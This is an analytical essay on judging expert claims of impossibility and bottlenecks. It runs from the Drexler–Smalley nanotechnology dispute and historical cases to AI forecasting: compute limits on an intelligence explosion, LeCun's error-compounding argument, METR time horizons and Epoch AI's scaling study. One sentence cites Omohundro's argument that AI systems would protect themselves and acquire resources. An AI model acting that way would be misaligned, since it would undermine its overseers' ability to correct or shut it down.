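- Could they have seen the result of the alternative, or only of what they did?
- Does a word such as "scaling" or "efficiency" mean the same thing in the speaker's field as it does in the claim?
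- What happened the last time the speaker, or someone they know, tried to remove the bottleneck?
- Did the other experts who agree reach their view separately?
- Which dated forecasts has the speaker made before, including the ones that failed?
- Would the listener raise the same doubts about motive if the speaker had reached the opposite conclusion?

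## How earlier claims of impossibility turned out

People who disagree with an engineer's "never" often mention experts who said the same about aeroplanes or atomic energy. These examples are hard to weigh, because some experts who called a thing impossible were right, and even those who were wrong had usually noticed a real difficulty. A dispute about nanotechnology that ran from 2001 to 2003 has a lot in common with current disputes about AI. In it, a Nobel laureate raised two short objections to claims that the other side had supported with a book full of calculations.

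### Drexler, Smalley and the molecular assembler

In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exact positions to control where each chemical reaction happened. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described a world transformed by these machines, some of which could copy themselves. His *Nanosystems* (1992) was a technical book of more than 500 pages on the physics of molecular bearings, gears, computers and factories. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the book describes devices that would each perform more than a million operations per second, and a factory of them that could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10^4 seconds (less than three hours).

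Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never". He reasoned that the bonding between atoms depends on all the atoms close by, so a machine that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours. That would take a separate arm for each atom, in a space about a nanometre across. The arms' fingers would be made of atoms too, so they couldn't all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. In his "sticky fingers" problem, the atom would bond to the fingers carrying it, and the machine often couldn't release it in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental.

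Drexler replied in an open letter, printed in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), that his design had no such fingers and didn't need them. It would position whole reactive molecules, like enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells. The atoms within each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so nothing else has to hold them.

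Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, made the same case in more detail. Many reactions involve only two reactants, and a machine can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip, as an experiment with a scanning microscope had already done. They also argued that neither problem can be fundamental, because ribosomes build precise molecules without suffering from either. Even if stickiness makes some reactions unworkable, many others may still work. Smalley himself said only that release would "often" fail, yet he concluded that assemblers would never exist.

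The idea Smalley attacked had some basis in *Engines of Creation*, which said that assemblers would bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern, a few at a time. Many readers pictured a robot picking up atoms. Drexler later described building "atom by atom" as an inaccurate popularisation. The finger objections therefore held against the popular picture but did not apply to the design in *Nanosystems*.

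### Smalley's argument from chemistry

In his reply to the open letter, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that used them couldn't make anything unstable in water, and that biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He said that if Drexler wanted enzyme-like chemistry without water, he would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

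Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or liquid. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, preventing most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He claimed that, with suitable reactants, each device could perform millions of steps per second as reliably as a computer switches bits. If some conditions gave the wrong product, the designer would choose other conditions or another product.

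Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

This was a much better objection than the one about fingers, because it applied to the machine Drexler had actually proposed and concerned things chemists can measure, namely how many reactions work and how often. Drexler mostly answered by citing *Nanosystems*, which contained calculations but no record of anyone carrying out the reactions.

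Smalley's argument also had weaknesses. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who took Drexler's side in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), cited experiments in which enzymes worked in liquids other than water. Smalley was an expert on carbon molecules, and enzymes belonged to a neighbouring field. He also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work. Nobody in 2003 could have provided such a strategy, whether or not assemblers were possible, so its absence was hardly evidence either way.

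### What outside reviewers concluded

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reviewed the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly at the request of the US Congress, and also considered more ambitious manufacturing systems. It found that the arguments for these systems used accepted scientific knowledge, but that their eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared work on the systems to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which people later built, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built and which rely on a cable material that nobody can yet make.

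The Royal Society in Britain was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the subject in 2015, noted that the Royal Society gave it only two pages, which seemed to address an older version of the idea. Open Philanthropy did not try to judge the technical arguments itself. The people it interviewed generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, but nobody suggested that the Drexler–Smalley exchange had settled the question. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected such manufacturing to work with only a limited range of materials. Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser, told Open Philanthropy (2014) that the idea appeared compatible with known physics, though many of Drexler's specific proposals might turn out to be wrong.

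Several years of calculation by Drexler, and more by his supporters, had not settled whether his designs were feasible. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it. The National Research Council observed that engineers could model the necessary tools on a computer but could not yet build them, and that building them might require other tools that did not exist either. Steven Edwards complained in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that *Nanosystems* described a manipulator arm of four million atoms without saying which atoms they were or how to put them together. The reviewers had not verified *Nanosystems* either. The National Research Council identified no specific flaw in it, but discussed the subject in about four pages.

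### Where the matter stands in 2026

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, but researchers can now carry out a few of the basic reactions. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and detects atoms with a tiny electric current. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a version in which tall, sharp molecules stand on the surface and a flat piece of silicon replaces the tip. Each molecule can both image the silicon and react with it.

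In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used such tools to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs. They also lengthened some pairs into chains of four carbon atoms standing out from the surface. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon and removed atoms as well as adding them.

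| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
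| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The fat-fingers problem did not stop any of this, because a single tool molecule was enough and no extra arms had to hold the neighbouring atoms. Stickiness was a real problem. The first tool carried its carbon pair on a germanium atom, and the bond to the germanium had to break before any other bond did for the tool to release the carbon when the researchers pulled the silicon away. Blue and colleagues calculated that breaking the germanium–carbon bond takes 5.213 electronvolts and breaking the new silicon–carbon bond takes 5.184. These values were too close for them to predict which bond would break. The tool released its carbon only about half the time, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead.

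The researchers dealt with this in two ways. To place carbon, Cowie and colleagues covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the two atoms where the carbon should attach, which raised the success rate to 93%. To remove silicon, Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly. The new tool kept its carbon and removed a silicon atom every time. Designers can therefore sometimes avoid the difficulty Smalley identified, and sometimes use it.

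The experiments have not settled his doubt about the number of reliable reactions. They involve only a handful of reactions, in a vacuum and at very low temperatures, and the researchers stop to take a new image after each small movement of the tool. All the results come from one company, CBN Nano Technologies, whose team includes Freitas and Merkle, so independent replication would strengthen the evidence a good deal.

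Reliability is also far from what a factory would need. If the four carbon steps on prepared silicon are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 0.70. A hundred steps that each succeed 93% of the time would all succeed about seven times in 10,000. Building an arm of four million atoms, two at a time, would take two million steps. For an even chance of making no mistake, the failure rate would have to be about one in three million, compared with one in 15 for placing a single pair. A machine that could find and repair its errors could tolerate far more of them, and Blue and colleagues report taking a first step towards this by removing a stray silicon atom.

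### Flight, atomic energy and blood tests

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, argued in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 that a machine able to carry a person through the air at will would need a new metal or a new force. The main bottleneck he cited was size. If a designer doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. That rule is correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast, if its engine is light and powerful enough. In October 1903 Newcomb added in *The Independent* that an aeroplane would fall as soon as it slowed down, and asked how its pilot could land without wrecking it. The Wright brothers had already landed gliders hundreds of times, and they flew a powered machine that December.

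Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", as *The Times* reported it. His bottleneck was also real. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

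Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read the report and looked for a way round it. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory. Szilard later recalled realising that a neutron could reach a nucleus without being repelled, because it has no electric charge. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself and the number of neutrons would double with each generation. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about 10^24.

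Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work, and one of his early candidates, beryllium, does not. The element turned out to be uranium. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that its nuclei split after absorbing neutrons, and the first self-sustaining chain reaction followed in 1942. So in 1933 neither Rutherford nor Szilard could point to a working method, and Szilard had only worked out what an element would have to do to remove Rutherford's bottleneck.

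The specialists who doubted Theranos were right. The American company claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In 2015 Eleftherios Diamandis, a clinical chemist, reviewed its claims in the journal *Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine* and judged most of them exaggerated. One bottleneck was that blood squeezed from a finger mixes with fluid from the surrounding tissue, and some of its cells break. Meaghan Bond and Rebecca Richards-Kortum measured successive drops from the same finger in 2015 and found that they had to average six to nine drops to get results as consistent as those from a vein. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines.

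Theranos ran many of its tests on ordinary laboratory analysers, which could give accurate results, but this did not support its claim that its own device could do so. The specialists had not said that a drop of blood was useless, since people with diabetes use one to measure their glucose every day.

### How famous predictions about AI fared

Some predictions about AI have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) sorted predictions by what they claimed and by the method behind them, such as an explicit model, a philosophical argument or expert judgement. They also examined five well-known examples to see which assumptions each prediction relied on and how well the prediction had held up.

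The earliest was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers included some of the best-qualified people alive. They thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts, but those problems took decades. Armstrong and colleagues treat the proposal as a warning about expert judgement because the organisers' confidence would have seemed reasonable at the time.

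The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that early progress in game-playing and translation had stalled because the programs followed explicit rules, whereas people can tolerate ambiguity and see what matters in a situation without checking everything. Armstrong and colleagues give him considerable credit for this diagnosis. Though an outsider, he had recognised the weaknesses of the methods of 1965 better than many of the researchers who used them.

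Dreyfus's case was weaker when he extended it from those methods to what computers could ever do. He had mocked the poor play of chess programs, but in 1967 he lost a game to one called Mac Hack. Later researchers got past many of the obstacles he had described by training neural networks on examples instead of writing the rules by hand. His claim would have held up very well if he had limited it to programs built from explicit rules.

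The optimist Ray Kurzweil also had a mixed record. Volunteers who checked the predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* judged roughly half of them correct, a much lower share than he had claimed. The other two examples were John Searle's Chinese room, an argument about whether a computer can understand anything, and Stephen Omohundro's argument that many AI systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Both are harder to grade because they contain few dated predictions.

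Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that predictions of every kind need wider margins of uncertainty. They also preferred explicit models to expert judgement, but the Drexler–Smalley dispute suggests a limit to that preference. Drexler had written out his model, so his critics could have looked for a wrong step in it, which they could not have done with a bare opinion. But nobody could learn the error rate of a real reaction from his calculations.

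### Why these cases give no base rate

Such cases don't by themselves show that experts who say "impossible" are usually wrong. Smalley himself had once suggested that they are, and Drexler quoted this back at him. Freitas and Merkle compared chemists who dismissed assemblers to Admiral William Leahy, who said of the atomic bomb in 1945, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

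People remember Leahy because he was so badly wrong, but they rarely remember the experts who correctly rejected unworkable designs. In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines. It was right, but few people mention this in arguments about new technology. Such selective memory can greatly distort a collection of examples. Suppose experts make 1,000 claims of impossibility and 900 are correct. If people remember 30% of the mistakes but only 1% of the correct claims, they will remember 30 mistakes and nine correct claims. The experts will seem to have been wrong 77% of the time, when they were wrong 10% of the time.

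Claims that something will never be built make the count even less reliable, because they are settled only when somebody builds it. A historian who counted only the settled claims would find every one mistaken, even if nearly all the unsettled ones were correct. Theranos is an exception because its critics were judging a product already on sale, so testing could settle whether it worked. People remember those critics largely because the company's collapse was a scandal.

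These cases help show where such arguments go wrong. Newcomb, Rutherford and Dreyfus each found a real obstacle to one method and wrongly drew a conclusion about every method. Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem was also a real obstacle, but he generalized from one method to all methods without support. The critics of Theranos had found a real obstacle too, and they were right. So judges can't tell which kind of case they face just by confirming that a bottleneck exists. But the Theranos critics claimed much less than the others, and the company could have refuted them by publishing a comparison with ordinary tests.

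The cases also show that an obstacle can take years to overcome even after someone has found a possible way around it. Szilard's idea took nine years to become a working reactor. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019, based on the 45 years between the first hand-operated self-copying machine and the first automatic one. Those dates passed without an assembler, so Smalley would have been right if he had written "not within 20 years" instead of "never".

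## Rebuilding the bottleneck argument and checking its numbers

Rutherford was right that nearly all his protons missed, and Newcomb was right that weight grows faster than wing area. Both went wrong in steps they never wrote down. An engineer who names a bottleneck usually leaves out similar steps, and a listener has to fill them in before they can check the argument.

### Six questions

A complete argument from a bottleneck answers six questions:

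1. Which quantity sets the limit, and in what unit?
2. How much of it does the system need?
3. How much is there now?
4. How fast are the need and the supply growing?
5. What could replace it, or reduce the need for it?
6. When does the limit bind, and is that before the date in the claim?

The listener should fill each gap in the argument with the answer the speaker would most likely give, and ask the speaker if possible. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection did not apply to *Nanosystems* because Drexler's design had no fingers.

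Simple arithmetic gives the sixth answer once the others are in place. Suppose the supply is m times the need, the need grows by a factor of a each year, and the supply grows by a factor of b. The limit binds after

years = ln(m) / ln(a/b)

If supply is 100 times the need, and the need quadruples every year while supply doubles, the need will overtake supply in 6.6 years. Halving the estimate of today's supply brings that date forward by only one year. But if supply triples every year, it takes 16 years, and if supply quadruples, it never happens. If there is time to check only one number, a growth rate is usually the best one to check.

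A gap in an argument may defeat it or only weaken it. To find out which, a listener can fill the gap with the most favourable value the speaker could reasonably defend. If the conclusion still doesn't follow, the argument fails. This happens when the speaker has compared a rate with a total, when a substitute is already on sale, or when the limit takes effect in 2034 but the claim was about 2030. If the conclusion follows from the favourable value but not from other reasonable ones, the argument is weaker the less likely that value is. Rough figures are often good enough. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three doesn't change the conclusion if the shortfall is a factor of a thousand.

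The claim may still be true if the argument for it fails, since the speaker may have a better reason they haven't given. The questions also apply to optimists. Anyone who says that AI training will keep growing at its present rate is assuming that there will be enough chips and electricity in every year of the trend.

### Amdahl's law

Many bottleneck arguments concern a process in which one part gets much faster and another does not. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to the formula for this case:

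S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and the work that fills 90 of them becomes ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the job takes 19 hours and is about 5.3 times faster. Even if the 90 hours shrank to zero, the other 10 would remain, so speeding up that part alone can never make the job more than 10 times faster.

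The formula helps correct exaggeration on either side. If AI makes coding ten times faster and coding takes half of a research team's time, the team works 1.8 times as fast. That is far less than the tenfold gain an optimist might promise, because the other half of the work hasn't sped up, but a sceptic who says that coding "isn't the bottleneck" may still have to accept a gain of 80%.

Most of the disagreement will be about p, and p can change. Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same job in the same proportions. A team that can write code almost instantly may build a simulator to replace some of its slow experiments, which shrinks the part that seemed fixed. So the ceiling of 10 in the example holds only until someone finds a way to do less of the slow part.

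### The elasticity of substitution

Economists have a more general formula for how far one input can replace another, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. For research that uses compute K and labour L, it is

output = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 0 the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at very high values either can replace the other. At exactly σ = 1 the formula above is undefined, and output becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

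With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the function simplifies to 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. If labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1, the second term approaches zero and output approaches 2. Amdahl's law is the same σ = 0.5 case, with p as the weight on the input that improves.

The table shows how much output grows when labour increases and compute does not, again with equal weights.

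| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

Output has a ceiling if and only if σ is below 1, but that ceiling can be too high to matter. At σ = 0.9, it is 512 times the starting output, so showing that σ is below 1 is not enough to show that the bottleneck will matter.

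### Would scarce compute stop AI from speeding up AI research?

Some people expect that AI systems able to do AI research would improve their own software, become better researchers as a result, and repeat the cycle until progress became explosive, without any new chips. A common objection is that research also needs experiments, which need compute, so a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

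Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this dispute into a question about σ. In their model, the quality of algorithms A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F is the production function above, θ is a constant, and λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. The exponent φ describes whether ideas become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A while K stays fixed.

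If σ is below 1, F approaches its ceiling, and growth becomes explosive only if φ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu think such a high φ is fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced explosive growth without AI. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive if φ + λ exceeds 1, which is a much easier condition to meet.

To estimate σ, they looked at how laboratories responded to prices. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, then compute and researchers are good substitutes. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, far above 1.

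They then changed one assumption, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the best current model that a laboratory could run, because convincing experiments may have to grow as the best models do. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing extra.

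So the same 27 observations support either side, depending on whether the scarce input is calculation or large experiments, and neither estimate is strong enough to settle which it is. To estimate research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but if raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should have changed it little.

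The data also come from laboratories staffed by people. An AI workforce might raise the ratio of labour to compute far above anything in the sample. It might also get better at drawing conclusions from small experiments, an ability the model holds fixed. If researchers can learn from a run a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand times as many runs with the same compute, and much of the bottleneck goes away.

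Other work has mostly assumed a value for the elasticity instead of measuring it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological progress with a function that in effect sets σ to 1. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. On those figures, ten times the labour yields about five times the research effort, and there is no ceiling on the gains from adding more. But the 70% describes research in general, and AI laboratories spend unusually large sums on compute.

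*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu but studies a different elasticity, the one between research tasks. In its model, better technology makes AI labour cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. This is Amdahl's law with p, the share of tasks AI can do, rising over time. By design, the model excludes the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop the process.

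An engineer who cites compute as the obstacle therefore has a coherent argument that lacks one essential number, and so does an optimist who dismisses the obstacle. The engineer's claim is easier to defend if it is only that scarce compute will prevent explosive progress, which requires a σ below 1 and a φ no greater than 1. To claim that scarce compute will stop AI from speeding up research at all, the engineer needs a σ so low that the ceiling on the rate of research is close to the present rate. Even at σ = 0.5, research could go almost twice as fast as it does now.

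### LeCun's argument about accumulating errors

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each one depends on those before it. Yann LeCun has argued that this dooms such models. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the argument from his slides. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

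P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, P is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000 tokens. According to the slide, nobody can fix this without a major redesign.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) says the algebra is fine. But even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't establish how low the error rate e can go. An even chance of success over n tokens requires e to be about 0.69/n, so an answer of 100,000 tokens needs an error rate of around seven in a million. LeCun accepts that training can lower e, and whether the models are doomed depends on how far.

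The premises are doubtful too. One of them, stated on the slide, is that errors are independent. Suppose that answers of 100 tokens contain one error on average. If the errors fall independently, 37% of answers have none. If they come in clusters of ten within a single answer, at least 90% have none. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that in a 2024 interview LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption.

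Another premise is that e is constant. In practice, some tokens are almost certain, such as the end of a familiar name, while others determine the whole approach to a problem. If only five tokens in a hundred carry any real risk, n should be five and e should be the error rate for those five.

The most important premise is that errors are permanent, because even a modest ability to correct them removes the exponential decline. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and after going wrong has a 10% chance at each step of detecting the error and getting back on track. In the long run it is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91%. Its chance of being on track is already about 91% after 100 steps, compared with 37% if it can never recover, and is the same after 10,000 steps.

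There is good evidence that models have some ability to recover from their mistakes. One commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* considers it a sufficient rebuttal that models do better when they reason step by step, even though this increases n, the length of the output. That refutes the claim that a longer output must be worse, but it doesn't show how often models recover on long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared about 30 failed attempts by an older model with about 30 by a newer one, and found the newer model markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. Both still struggled when the environment gave no sign that they had gone wrong.

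### Ord's constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord fitted a related model to METR's data on time horizons. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

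Because the curve has only one free parameter, the 50% horizon fixes all the others:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 50% horizon × 0.322

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original data, METR's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The model behind these ratios predicts 19 minutes for the 80% horizon, which is close enough given the noise.

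Ord's explanation resembles LeCun's. A long task has many steps, failing any of them fails the task, and agents are poor at recovering. But Ord measured the failure rate and expected it to keep falling as models improved, since METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months. He did not claim that the rate was exactly constant or that the result would hold for other kinds of task.

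Horizons kept growing, by about sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper (METR, 2026). By March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at almost 12 hours. In Ord's model, a half-life of 59 minutes means a failure rate of 1.2% per minute of human work, and a half-life of 12 hours means about 0.1%. The tests changed a little and the later figure is very uncertain, but these problems could hardly account for a twelvefold drop in the failure rate. These agents still write one token at a time, with tools that report some of their mistakes. LeCun didn't specify on his slide whether adding such tools would count as a major redesign.

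Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, did not fit Ord's ratio. Its 50% horizon on METR's older set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 27 minutes in its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The model could sometimes do very long tasks but was no more reliable than its predecessors on short ones.

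By then Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate appeared to fall for every model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and withdrew the constant rate. With the typical value Hamilton found for AI agents, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to 27 minutes but still well above it, and Ord said the difference puzzled him.

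### How much of the gap comes from the curve

METR estimates an agent's 50% and 80% horizons by fitting a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to the agent's successes and failures at all task lengths and reading off where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how this can exaggerate the gap between the two horizons. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

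METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success and leaving the results on longer tasks unchanged. The 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2.

Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both extremes to Opus 4.5 gives a 50% horizon of 188 minutes and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, near Ord's 0.32. One curve might not produce both changes, so this is the most that curve-fitting could explain, and it probably explains less. The choice of tasks also matters. In a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a METR researcher gave an 80% horizon of 42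 minutes on the newer set of tasks for what seems to be the same model.

The agreement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no stronger. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the model completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four. A smooth curve fits that pattern poorly, and there were few tasks in that range.

Part of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length evidently vary a lot in difficulty. Ord warned in a footnote that such a mixture would look like a falling failure rate even if the rate were constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its overall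 success rate is 80% at 20 minutes and 50% at 91 minutes, so the ratio of those times is 0.22 instead of 0.32.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's fitted curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. The curve fits equally well with failure rates that rise during a task, so it does not follow from Hamilton's result that they fall, and Ord may have given up the constant rate too soon.

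Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show whether failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Zhao found no evidence in them that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For the five strongest models on the older set of tasks, failure rates seemed to rise, although this could also mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs. The analysis is a preprint that relies on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and AI assistants did much of the derivation.

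So Ord's ratio of 0.32 has failed as a rule for METR's data as a whole, though his explanation for individual tasks remains possible. LeCun's conclusion has less support. Success does fall as tasks get longer, but the failure rate has fallen by a large factor, and the formula sets no limit on how far it can fall.

An engineer can still reasonably doubt that agents will soon do long jobs at 99% reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is a twentieth of the one on METR's curve, and that we can't tell from the data which curve is right. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

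### Epoch AI's study of the limits to 2030

In 2024 the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year, and many people doubted that this could last. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* answered all six questions for four possible bottlenecks and is still a good example of how to answer them.

Epoch AI expressed every limit as the number of FLOP in the largest training run it would allow by 2030. If the trend continued, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The table shows what each input would allow.

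| Bottleneck | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The tightest constraint determines how large a training run can be. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that power would limit its size first, followed by chips. But the low end of every range except latency falls short of that target, so the conclusion holds only if none of the other three constraints turns out to be near the bottom of its range.

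**Power.** Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the training run needed 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

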